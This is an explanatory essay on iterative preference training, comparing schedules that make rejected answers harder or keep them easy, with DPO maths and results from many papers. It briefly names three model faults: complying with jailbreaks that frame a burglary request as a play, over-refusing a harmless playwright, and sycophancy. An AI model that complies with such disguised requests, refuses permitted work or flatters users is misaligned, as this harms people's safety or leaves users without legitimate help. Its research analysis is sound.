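# Difficulty scheduling in iterative preference training and the robustness of the resulting alignment

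## How preference training in rounds works, and what makes a negative hard

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and then to follow instructions from examples that people have written. In a further stage, preference training, the developer gives it pairs of answers to the same request, one marked better and the other worse, and adjusts it to make the better kind more likely. Much of what developers call alignment (making a model helpful, truthful and unwilling to assist with harm) happens at this stage.

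A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected, and the rejected answer is also called the negative. Developers can train a model once on a fixed set of pairs, or they can train it in rounds. In each round the current model writes new answers, a judge compares them, and the model trains on the result before the next round begins. Since the model usually writes its own negatives, they improve as it does, and after a few rounds the two answers in a pair can be difficult to tell apart. Some methods deliberately speed this up. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask the model for a rejected answer worth 3 out of 10 in the first round, 5 in the second and 9 in the third. Researchers disagree about whether harder negatives teach a model finer distinctions or leave it with little to learn from, and about whether the resulting behaviour persists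 outside the training setting.

### One round, and the same prompt two rounds later

Suppose a user writes, "I dropped my phone in the sink. What should I do?" The model writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A judge then scores them. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a separate network trained to score answers), a stronger language model, or the model being trained. In round one, the best answer is to switch the phone off, dry the outside and leave it unplugged. The worst is to plug it in and see whether it still charges. The first becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one, and it takes no expertise to see that the first is better.

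By round three the model no longer recommends charging the wet phone. Its best and worst answers both begin with switching the phone off and drying the outside. The next step in the best answer is to stand the phone in moving air with the port facing down, while in the worst it is to bury the phone in a bag of rice overnight. The worst answer is still mostly good advice, but rice, though a popular remedy, does little and can leave particles in the port. A judge has to know this to label the pair correctly, and a judge with a preference for home remedies may well choose the wrong answer.

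Once the answers are labelled, the developer trains the model on them before it writes the next batch, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that works on the preference pairs directly. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers fit a preference model to existing human comparisons, have the current model write several answers to each prompt, use the preference model to pick the most and least preferred, and apply DPO to those pairs. Repeating the writing and labelling each round takes a lot of compute. DPO also needs a reference model, a frozen copy against which it measures change, and the developer usually resets this to the newly trained model at the end of each round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that this can carry errors forward, because if noisy labels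 push the model off course in one round, the next round starts from that model.

How badly errors compound is not settled. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed a close relative of DPO. They proved that when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current model, the training loop can oscillate forever if preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and can collapse onto a handful of answers if preferences are strongly ordered. With gentler settings, the loop converges. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, where the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But the reward in their theory is the probability that the model already gives to its own answer, so the theorem mainly guarantees self-consistency and does not obviously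 extend to a model that grades answers for quality. Developers can also restart from the initial model each round instead of building on the last. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a small model trained this way showed no growth in the two traits tested with restarts, one of which was misanthropy.

### The loss and its gradient

Before DPO, developers trained a reward model on human comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, collapsed the two steps into one. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, on which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. That probability is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any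 number into one between 0 and 1. They then use a known result about the best model for a given reward $r$, when there is a penalty for straying from the reference model: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x.$$

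Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other, so the prompt term cancels, and no separate reward model is necessary. What remains is an implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\,[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. It records how much likelier an answer has become since the developer froze the reference. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $d$ for the difference $\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$, the DPO loss for one pair is

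$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d) = \log\bigl(1+e^{-d}\bigr).$$

The loss falls as $d$ grows, that is, as the chosen answer gains probability on the rejected one by comparison with the reference model.

Training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ against the gradient of this loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr].$$

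Apart from the constant, the gradient is a weight times a direction. The weight, $1-\sigma(d)$, sets how strongly the pair affects the update. It is 0.5 at $d = 0$, where the model has moved toward neither answer. It falls to about 0.12 at $d = 2$, where the model has already shifted well toward the chosen answer, and rises to about 0.73 at $d = -1$, where the model has shifted toward the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, $d = 2$ means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, nearly half a billion. The factor can be this large because a long answer's probability is a product over hundreds of tokens (the word fragments in which models write), so a shift of 0.1 in log-probability per token over 200 tokens is enough. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight, the model could degenerate.

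The update's direction is the difference between two log-likelihood gradients, and it raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. When the two answers open with the same words, as the round-three answers about the phone do, the contributions from the shared opening cancel exactly, so only the words from the first difference onward affect the update.

The reset at the start of each round makes the model and its reference the same network, so at the first step both ratios equal 1, their logarithms equal 0, and $d$ is 0 for every pair. Every pair, including the charger pair and the rice pair, therefore starts with a weight of 0.5, and the earliest updates differ only in the direction factor. The judge's scores don't change this, because DPO uses only which answer won, not by how much. The reset also discards the progress recorded in the weights, so a pair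 that had reached 0.12 by the end of round two would start again from 0.5 if the developer reused it in round three. The weights spread out as the round goes on. Pairs that the model quickly learns to rank lose influence, while pairs that it keeps ranking wrongly, including mislabelled ones, keep theirs.

If early updates depend on the direction alone, the length of that vector matters. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this length is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so the update shrinks toward zero as the representations converge. The theorem concerns answers with similar representations, but two equally good answers can be worded quite differently. The vector may then be long even though the choice of which answer to label as preferred is nearly random.

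### Quality gap, prompt difficulty, attack strength

So far "hard" has meant that the two answers in a pair are close in quality. Researchers also use the word for prompts that a model seldom answers well, and for adversarial prompts that often make it misbehave. Readers can easily apply a result about one kind of difficulty to another by mistake.

The quality gap is the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and a negative is hard when the gap is small. The judge's own scores are the obvious way to measure the gap, but they can be too coarse. When Xu and colleagues had Mistral-7B grade its own answers out of 5, about 80 per cent received a 4. A judge like that will give the same score to many answers that a careful reader could rank.

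Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure a pair's difficulty without any scores. They split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on one half, and compute the DPO loss on each pair in the other half. A high validation loss means that a model trained on similar pairs still ranks this one wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. They average the loss over three runs and later use the ranking to filter data. As a check, they also record the "learned step", the point in training after which $d$ stays above 0.4. The two measures correlate at 0.92 or more in each of the four models tested, and the order of the pairs changes little with the training sample or random seed. Validation loss is related to the quality gap but distinct from it. A pair with a wide gap can still have a high loss, for example because its labels are reversed or because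 the model knows little about the subject.

Prompt difficulty is a property of the request and can be defined before any preference pair is formed. For questions with a known answer, it is measured by the success rate $p$, the share of the model's attempts that are correct. For open-ended requests, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sample ten answers and average their scores from a reward model, with a low mean indicating a hard prompt. Difficulty rankings partly agree between models (the rank correlation between two of them was about 0.68). To test the effect of difficulty, they varied only the prompts and always paired the best of five answers with the worst. Tulu-3-8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 24.2 per cent against a fixed opponent when trained on the hardest quarter of prompts, and 29.5 per cent when trained on an equal number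 of easier prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, the win rates were 34.3 per cent with the hardest prompts and 34.8 per cent with easier ones. Prompt difficulty therefore seems to matter in its own right, at least for weaker models, but the gap between the best and worst answers could still vary from prompt to prompt, which may explain some of the effect.

Attack strength is the share of attempts in which the current model gives a harmful answer to an adversarial prompt. Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. For example, someone who wants instructions for burglary might ask for them as dialogue in a play. The attack success rate is the share of prompts in a whole collection that draw a harmful answer, and a lower rate is safer. A prompt's strength depends on the model and can change as the model is trained. The same prompt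 may work nine times in ten before training and once in a hundred after three rounds.

A pair can be hard in one sense and easy in another. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model might reply "Canberra" in one sample and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" in the next. The prompt is very easy, but the negative is very hard because the two answers differ only in wording. An olympiad problem that the model solves once in fifty attempts is a very hard prompt, but when a correct solution is paired with a wrong one, an automatic checker scores them 1 and 0, the widest gap it can report. The burglary play, if it usually works, is a strong attack, but any competent judge will correctly label a pair made of a polite refusal and a full set of instructions. Conversely, a blunt request for the same instructions, which the model always refuses, is a weak attack, but two refusals that differ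 slightly in tone make a hard pair. A plan to raise difficulty each round therefore needs to specify which kind of difficulty will increase.

### Why negatives harden without a schedule

When the model writes its own negatives, they become harder even if no one intends it. How this happens depends on where the chosen answers come from.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, which takes its chosen answers from an existing dataset. The current model answers the same prompts, and the next model trains to favour the dataset's answers over those attempts, with a loss much like DPO's and no judge. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset's answers as human, although the dialogues in their experiments came from UltraChat, whose makers produced it with OpenAI's models. One prompt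 asks how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The dataset's answer says that it lacks current data but that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The starting model answered with exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which look invented. After one iteration, the model disclaimed up-to-date statistics and described the options in general terms, much as the dataset's answer does. The following iteration uses answers of that kind as its negatives, so the negatives become more like the chosen answers, which stay the same. Chen and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, training converges exactly when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. Their average gain over six standard tests shrank accordingly, from 2.66 points in the first iteration to 1.32 in the second. Xu and colleagues object that SPIN always takes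 the dataset's answer to be the better one, which may be false and becomes more doubtful as the model catches up.

Self-rewarding training has the model write both answers in each pair. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each new prompt and grade each one from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, averaging three gradings. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, discarded ties, trained with DPO and repeated the process. The quality gap in these pairs depends on how widely the model's answers vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of four answers are on average about two standard deviations apart, whatever the mean. Training makes poor answers rarer, so the curve narrows and the gap shrinks even as the average improves. Wang and colleagues ran this procedure on Llama 3.1 8B and found that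 the gap, as scored by a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over the rounds.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses questions with an answer key. In each round, Pang and colleagues sampled up to 30 worked solutions per question, paired correct ones with wrong ones, and trained with DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the correct solution. They also reset the reference model each round. Solutions score either 1 or 0, so the score gap within a pair stays the same across rounds, but wrong solutions become scarcer. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because for many questions the model no longer produced a wrong answer. In the later rounds they made the sampling more random in the hope of collecting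 more mistakes. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, yields no pair, so the remaining pairs come from questions it sometimes gets right, and the mix of prompts changes from round to round. Gains shrank here too, with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rising from 55.6 per cent to 73.1, 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6 over four rounds. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same method to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, with the model's own judgments in place of an answer key.

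### Durable results and narrow fixes

Suppose that after several rounds a model no longer tells people to charge a wet phone and no longer writes burglary manuals in the form of a play. This result is durable if it holds in conditions that the training did not include. On an out-of-distribution test, which uses kinds of tasks or attacks absent from training, the model should also avoid the popular but wrong remedy for a burn or a stalled car. It should refuse the burglary request when a new attack puts it in another language or spreads it over ten harmless-looking messages. The behaviour should also persist after further training, such as on a company's customer-service transcripts. A narrow fix holds only on prompts that resemble the training prompts.

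A low attack success rate is weak evidence of durability unless the model still answers harmless requests. A model that refuses a playwright who wants a burglary scene with no usable detail has learned to react to the theatrical framing, and has replaced its earlier fault with over-refusal.

Tests can also be out-of-distribution to different degrees. Wang and colleagues apply the term to tests of maths, science, factual accuracy and coding for a model that they trained on general instructions. These tasks do differ from the training tasks, but the tests involve no deliberate attempt to make the model fail. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it generalises beyond the training distribution.

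Many papers on preference training instead report a score on one of a few benchmarks that measure how highly a language model, acting as judge, rates the answers. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The result is the model's win rate, usually adjusted for length to correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard uses the same kind of comparison with harder prompts and an earlier version of GPT-4 as the opponent. In MT-Bench, the judge grades two-turn conversations on a scale from 1 to 10.

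Win rate is a useful measure, but it can rise while other kinds of quality fall. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent between the first model and the third, while the average answer more than doubled in length and accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 57.5 to 53.1 per cent. They ran no safety evaluation, so it is unknown whether the same rounds made the model easier or harder to misuse.

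## The case for making negatives harder each round

A preference pair can correct only a mistake that the model might still make. Once the model in the phone example has stopped telling people to charge a wet phone, many more pairs rejecting this advice would mostly confirm a distinction it already draws. People also want subtler qualities in an answer, such as a remedy that not only sounds familiar but also works. On this view, a model learns these only from pairs in which both answers are decent and one is slightly better. Xu and colleagues reason this way. They consider pairs with a wide gap in quality useful while the model is still learning basic preferences, but expect them to add nothing later. They therefore deliberately raise the quality of the negatives instead of waiting for the model's own progress to raise it.

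Search engineers adopted a similar practice around 2020. In dense retrieval, a neural network turns queries and passages into vectors, and the system returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to the query's. Training pulls a query towards a passage that answers it and pushes it away from negatives, which are passages that don't. Random passages make poor negatives because they are too easy. The network soon separates a question about phone repair from a passage on medieval taxation, and after that the pair has no effect. So engineers use the half-trained network to search the whole collection, train it on the wrong passages it ranks highest, and repeat with the improved network. But some of those "wrong" passages are right answers that no annotator had marked, and training pushes the query away from them. A judge who picks the wrong answer from a close preference pair does similar damage,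 because training then favours the worse answer.

### A rising score for the rejected answer

Xu and colleagues themselves provide the most direct test of the argument. Their method gives the model each prompt twice, once asking for an answer worth 10 out of 10 and once asking for an answer worth less. It needs no judge, because it labels the answer to the 10-point request as chosen and the other as rejected, whatever their actual quality. Xu and colleagues prove that the higher request should produce the better answer, but the proof assumes that the score a model associates with an answer centres on the answer's true quality. A check with a separate reward model gave some support, since its average rating rose with the requested score.

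Training started from a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that had already gone through one stage of preference training. It then ran for three rounds under each of two schedules. One raised the requested score for the negative from 3 to 5 to 7, while the other kept it at 3. Both schedules start at 3, so their first-round results are identical.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate, rising / fixed (%) | Raw win rate, rising / fixed (%) | MT-Bench, rising / fixed |
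|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4 / 23.4 | 21.6 / 21.6 | 5.8 / 5.8 |
| 2 | 24.2 / 22.8 | 23.5 / 20.4 | 6.0 / 5.9 |
| 3 | 25.9 / 23.7 | 24.9 / 21.4 | 6.0 / 5.9 |

Two further rounds of training added 0.3 points to the length-controlled win rate with easy negatives and 2.5 points with harder ones. This is what the argument predicts, but the differences are small. The win rates come from the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, where a rate near 25 per cent has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. Both models answered the same prompts, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but Xu and colleagues report no spread over repeated training runs. They also attribute minor differences on MT-Bench to chance.

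Xu and colleagues found that they had to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to $10^{-7}$ in round two and $10^{-8}$ in round three. Yet the rising schedule gained 0.8 points in round two and 1.7 in round three, when the steps were a tenth of the size. Either the hardest negatives were far more informative than the others, or part of the final gain is noise. The description of the method also gives the score of these hardest negatives, used in round three, as 9, whereas the results give 7, which is probably the score used in the experiment.

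Even if the gain is real, the schedule may not have caused it. Nobody ran the experiment with the score fixed at 5 or at 7, so negatives of constant, moderate quality might have worked just as well as negatives that improve each round. Asking for a 3-out-of-10 answer may also produce an exaggerated bad answer, unlike anything the model would normally write. Asking for a 7 would then help because it produces the model's ordinary mistakes, and the narrower quality gap would be incidental.

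The comparison also covers only one model. Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-Instruct-7B with the rising schedule too, and its win rate went from 32.5 to 33.9 to 34.5 per cent, but they did not train a fixed-score version for comparison. They tested neither model on harmful requests, jailbreaks or tasks far from ordinary chat. Wang and colleagues report the opposite result, with better performance when negatives stay at the level of a weaker, earlier model.

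### Close pairs in a fixed dataset

A developer can test the value of close pairs more cleanly with a fixed dataset, because only the order or selection of the pairs changes. Curriculum-DPO (Croitoru and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators on clearly different pairs first and close ones last. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models and adds prompt difficulty as a second dimension. An earlier version of this method was called 2D-Curri-DPO.

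Li and colleagues measure closeness as the difference between the scores that GPT-4 gives the two answers. For prompt difficulty, they sample ten answers, have another language model compute how predictable each one is, and take the standard deviation. They reason that a demanding or ambiguous prompt allows a wider range of answers. This measure correlates at 0.68 with human ratings of complexity and at only 0.12 with closeness. They split each scale into thirds to form a grid of nine cells and train on one cell at a time. The best of their four fixed routes runs diagonally, from simple prompts with clear pairs to complex prompts with close pairs. They reset the reference model whenever the model being trained has moved far enough away from it.

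On Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35.2 per cent with standard DPO, 38.5 with an order based on closeness alone, 35.9 with one based on prompt difficulty alone, and 41.2 with the diagonal route. The standard deviation over five runs was about one point. As a control, Li and colleagues kept the nine stages but assigned pairs to them at random, and the score fell to 34.5, so the division into stages doesn't explain the gain. Human raters preferred the diagonal model's answers in 58 per cent of comparisons with standard DPO, and standard DPO's answers in 27 per cent. The diagonal model's advantage grew from 4 percentage points on simple prompts with clear pairs to a maximum of 13 on complex prompts with close pairs, which is consistent with the argument for close pairs.

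This is better evidence than the Mistral experiment, but it supports a more modest claim, because the model still trains on all the easy pairs before the harder ones. Li and colleagues also did not test a hard-to-easy order, so some of the benefit could come from grouping pairs of similar difficulty rather than from starting with the easy ones.

Their theoretical explanation is weaker than their results. They argue that close pairs make training noisy because the implicit reward difference $d$ stays around zero, which makes the weight $1-\sigma(d)$ swing between 0 and 1. But when $d$ is near zero, the weight stays near 0.5. They do show that the curriculum makes training more robust to bad labels. When they flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random, standard DPO lost 0.47 points on MT-Bench and the diagonal route lost 0.30. A real judge, however, makes most of its mistakes on close pairs,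 which the curriculum trains on last.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, go further and discard the easy pairs. They use a separate model that has already had preference training to compute $d$ for every pair in a dataset, with the version from before that training as the reference. They keep the tenth of the pairs with the smallest $d$. They reason that, among pairs a model already ranks correctly, the weight in the DPO gradient is greatest when $d$ is close to zero, so these pairs should produce the largest updates.

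Training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on the selected tenth of each of four datasets gave length-controlled win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training it on a random tenth. The selected tenth did better than the full dataset on two of the four and about equally well on the other two. It also beat the study's own implementation of the method of Gao and colleagues, which favours pairs with a large margin, by 1.3 to 3.1 points.

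The gradient argument does not quite fit this experiment. Qi and colleagues calculate the weights for the model that selects the pairs, but the model they train starts out identical to its own reference, so every pair has the same initial weight. They also rank pairs by the signed value of $d$, lowest first, and a negative $d$ means that the selecting model prefers the rejected answer. If $d$ is negative for more than a tenth of a dataset, then every selected pair has a negative $d$. Such pairs may contain lessons that the selecting model missed, or they may be mislabeled.

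One of their checks suggests that labels matter. They also trained reward models on selected pairs and scored them on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Training on the hardest tenth of SHP, a dataset of human preferences, gave 70.6 per cent accuracy, but training on the hardest twentieth gave only 62.8 per cent. That twentieth still contains about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the selected tenth of another dataset that gave 75.9 per cent, so a shortage of data probably didn't cause the drop. Mislabelled pairs among the hardest examples are a more likely cause.

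The same test includes one of the few results on safety. On all four datasets, reward models trained on the selected tenth were better at recognising safe answers than those trained on the full dataset, but worse at judging reasoning. With the Skywork dataset, the selected tenth gave 84.5 per cent accuracy on safety, against 80.1 for the full dataset, and 61.4 per cent on reasoning, against 83.5. A random tenth did almost as badly on reasoning. Hard pairs may therefore help a reward model tell safe answers from unsafe ones, but a language model that has to refuse a disguised request faces a different task.

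Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, come closer to that task. To address the complaint that safety training with DPO is brittle outside its training distribution, they order the preference data by difficulty and update the reference model in stages. Their method matched the baseline's safety with 75 per cent of the data and separated safe from unsafe responses more clearly. The data saving is a gain in efficiency, but it leaves open whether close pairs produce refusals that hold up against a new kind of attack. The loss function may matter as much as the order of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) finds that close pairs which others filter out can still help under a supervised loss, which may partly explain why both camps report good results.

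### Harder prompts with the gap left wide

Some methods that developers describe as raising difficulty choose harder prompts rather than harder negatives. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAI-DPO, which selects new maths problems in each of eight rounds. The model attempts each candidate problem eight times. Rao and colleagues drop the problems it always or never solves, keep the hardest 70 per cent of the rest, and pair a correct solution with a wrong one. They also group problems by topic and draw more from the topics in which the model makes the most mistakes.

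Across four models, SAI-DPO averaged 0.8 to 1.8 points higher on eight maths tests than the same iterative training with random sampling. For the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 53.7 per cent with SAI-DPO and 52.0 per cent with random sampling. When Rao and colleagues trained this model on the easiest half of the pairs, it averaged 43.3 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent on the hardest half, so this model seems to have learned less from the easier material.

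Harder problems are not always better. Repeatedly sampling the hardest problems gave an average of only 50.1 per cent, as did a conventional progression from easy to hard. The model trained on the hardest problems beat SAI-DPO on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 difficult problems (31.7 against 23.7 per cent), but did worse on grade-school maths (82.8 against 89.1). Grouping problems by topic contributed more than measuring their difficulty. The average fell by 2.3 points when Rao and colleagues removed the grouping and by 1.2 when they removed the difficulty measure. Keeping every problem that the model sometimes solved gave 53.8 per cent, so the 70 per cent cut saved data without improving accuracy.

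Another approach is to write harder prompts. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) introduce eva ("evolving alignment via asymmetric self-play"), which alternates between a creator, which writes prompts, and a solver, the model being trained. The solver writes six answers to each existing prompt, and a reward model scores them. The creator then samples a quarter of the prompts, favouring those with the largest gap between the best and worst scores, and rewrites them with extra constraints or more reasoning steps. The next round uses 80 per cent rewritten and 20 per cent original prompts, and the solver trains on its best and worst answers to each. Another model's ratings of prompt complexity rose from 2.9 out of 5 to 3.8 after one iteration and 4.0 after three.

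Ye and colleagues started with Gemma-2-9B-it, which had a win rate of 41.3 per cent on Arena-Hard. An ordinary round of DPO raised this to 51.6, and a round of eva then raised it to 60.1. Any new prompts would have produced much of the second gain, since a round with the same number of fresh human prompts reached 59.8. After another round of each, the win rate was 62.0 with eva and 61.2 with human prompts. When each round used twice as many prompts, the win rate with human prompts fell from 53.2 per cent after the first round to 46.8 after the third, compared with 60.0 for eva after the third. The strongest case for eva is therefore that it can replace human prompts, and perhaps that it is more stable.

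In eva, the creator favours prompts whose best and worst answers are far apart, which is the opposite of choosing harder negatives, though people sometimes count eva as support for them. With this rule, the win rate after one round was 60.1 per cent. It was 57.5 when Ye and colleagues chose prompts without regard to the gap, and 52.3 when they inverted the rule to favour prompts whose best and worst answers were close. In a further test, they had the solver improve its best answer before pairing it with the worst, which should widen the gap, and the win rate rose to 61.9.

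These results undercut the general claim that close pairs are the informative ones, but they do not refute Xu and colleagues outright. A prompt can have a small gap because the model always answers it well or always answers it badly, and either way there is little to learn from it. Xu and colleagues instead narrow the gap on prompts of every kind. Ye and colleagues propose nearly the reverse of the general claim, that prompts with the greatest contrast between answers make preference training more efficient and help it generalise.

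The evidence for generalisation is weak. After the round of eva that added 8.5 points on Arena-Hard, accuracy on GSM8K went from 24.6 to 24.3 per cent, on the factual test TruthfulQA from 34.8 to 34.2, and on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro from 52.6 to 53.0. Gains on Arena-Hard also shrank from round to round. Ye and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the prompts become too hard for the solver and that the fixed reward model misjudges answers to prompts unlike those it was trained on. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that lasting progress requires developers to update the models that propose tasks and check answers as the solver improves.

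## The case for keeping negatives easy

Ye and colleagues got their best results from prompts whose best and worst answers were far apart. Other researchers go further and argue that pairs too hard for the model being trained do real damage. On this view, the developer should deliberately keep the quality gap wide in each round. In the phone example, a small model may lack any information about what rice does to a charging port, so it cannot learn from the round-three pair why moving air is better. It can still lower its loss on that pair by favouring other differences between the answers, such as length or phrasing, and the effect may carry over to its answers on other subjects.

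### Pairs beyond a model's capacity

The main evidence of damage comes from Gao and colleagues, whose method, Selective DPO, filters pairs by their validation loss. The losses come from six models, each trained on half of the data. The developer discards the pairs with the highest loss and trains the final model on the rest, from easy to hard. The ranking is fairly stable even across models, since four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 held-out pairs in much the same order over forty training runs.

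Gao and colleagues report raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that are 9 to 16 percentage points higher than with standard DPO. After training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-rated answers, Mistral-7B scored 28.9 per cent, against 12.5 with standard DPO, and Llama-3-8B scored 25.3, against 15.5. Correcting for length reduces the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers.

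For this comparison, they took the standard DPO scores from an earlier paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method, which may favour it. In a better-controlled experiment, they tuned the learning rate for standard DPO and reused it unchanged on the filtered data, with a reward model as the judge. Training on the filtered data still gave better results for all four models and on both datasets, and on UltraFeedback the hard pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 per cent. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

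Hard pairs might be harmful for reasons unrelated to the model's limits. Gao and colleagues tested three such reasons on Mistral-7B, using a smaller and cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. The first was that the labels were wrong, but reversing those of the hardest 40 per cent did not stop the decline. The second was that switching from easy to hard pairs made the model forget what it had learned earlier, but mixing random pairs into every batch did not help. The third was an unsuitable learning rate, but raising or lowering it made no difference.

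The label test is weak because reversing every label in a group helps only if more than half are wrong. If a quarter are wrong, reversal leaves three quarters wrong. One of the paper's baselines provides a better test, using a strong reward model to choose individual labels to reverse. This raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, so wrong labels probably explain only a small part of the damage, though they do explain some of it. The decline was steeper on UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, and Gao and colleagues found errors among the hardest pairs. One prompt asks for punctuation in a phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer supplies it, while the chosen answer goes on to describe the Pacific coast, which the prompt didn't request.

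Other examples from Gao and colleagues suggest that hard pairs are hard because of their subject matter. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answer imitates an excited, giggling small child in reply to requests such as putting spaces between words. Pairs near the point where performance starts to fall have correct labels, but they involve long sums or translation from Japanese into Filipino. When the researchers divided the data into easy, medium and difficult pairs, the gap between GPT-4's ratings of the two answers was nearly the same in each group. Selective DPO is therefore good evidence for removing pairs that a model cannot learn from, but only indirect evidence for keeping the quality gap wide.

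Removing them also hurt performance outside chat. On GSM8K maths problems, all four models scored lower with Selective DPO than with standard DPO. The difference was under 1 point for Gemma-2-9B, about 2 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 6 for Llama-3-8B, but Mistral-7B fell from 30.4 to 14.5 per cent. Keeping 60 per cent of the pairs instead of 50 brought Mistral back to 28.6. Gao and colleagues point out that the filter removes many mathematical pairs, and that Mistral often found the right answer but gave it in conversational prose, which the automatic marking rejected. The same filter had more than doubled Mistral's win rate, so a developer who looked only at chat benchmarks would have missed the loss.

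### Close pairs with correct labels

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, study the quality gap. They note that some published findings favour wide gaps, while others, like those of Qi and colleagues, favour small ones. To separate difficulty from other influences, they assume an oracle reward model, which gives every answer its true score. A small gap then means that two answers really are close in quality, rather than that a judge failed to see the difference.

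One study compared easy and hard pairs in reward-model training, DPO, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, particularly for smaller models, even when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest fifth of the data often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports the same pattern under plain DPO, using equal samples of 5,000 pairs.

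When an oracle replaces the judge, labeling mistakes can't explain why close pairs do worse. But the finding about the easiest fifth supports a weaker claim than Gao and colleagues make. If training on that fifth works as well as training on all the data, the remaining pairs add little on average, but they may do no harm.

Real judges sometimes mislabel close pairs, which gives developers a second reason to prefer pairs with wide gaps in quality. The method in *Less is More* (2025) takes one margin from an external reward model and another from DPO's implicit reward, and gives a pair low priority if either margin is small.

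A developer can also filter pairs during training, without fitting extra models first. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this with RAPPO, described in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*. In its basic form, RAPPO finds the pairs in each batch for which the reference model gives the chosen answer no more probability than the rejected one. It drops a few of those pairs with the highest current loss and trains on the rest of the batch. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this gives a tighter bound on generalisation error than standard DPO.

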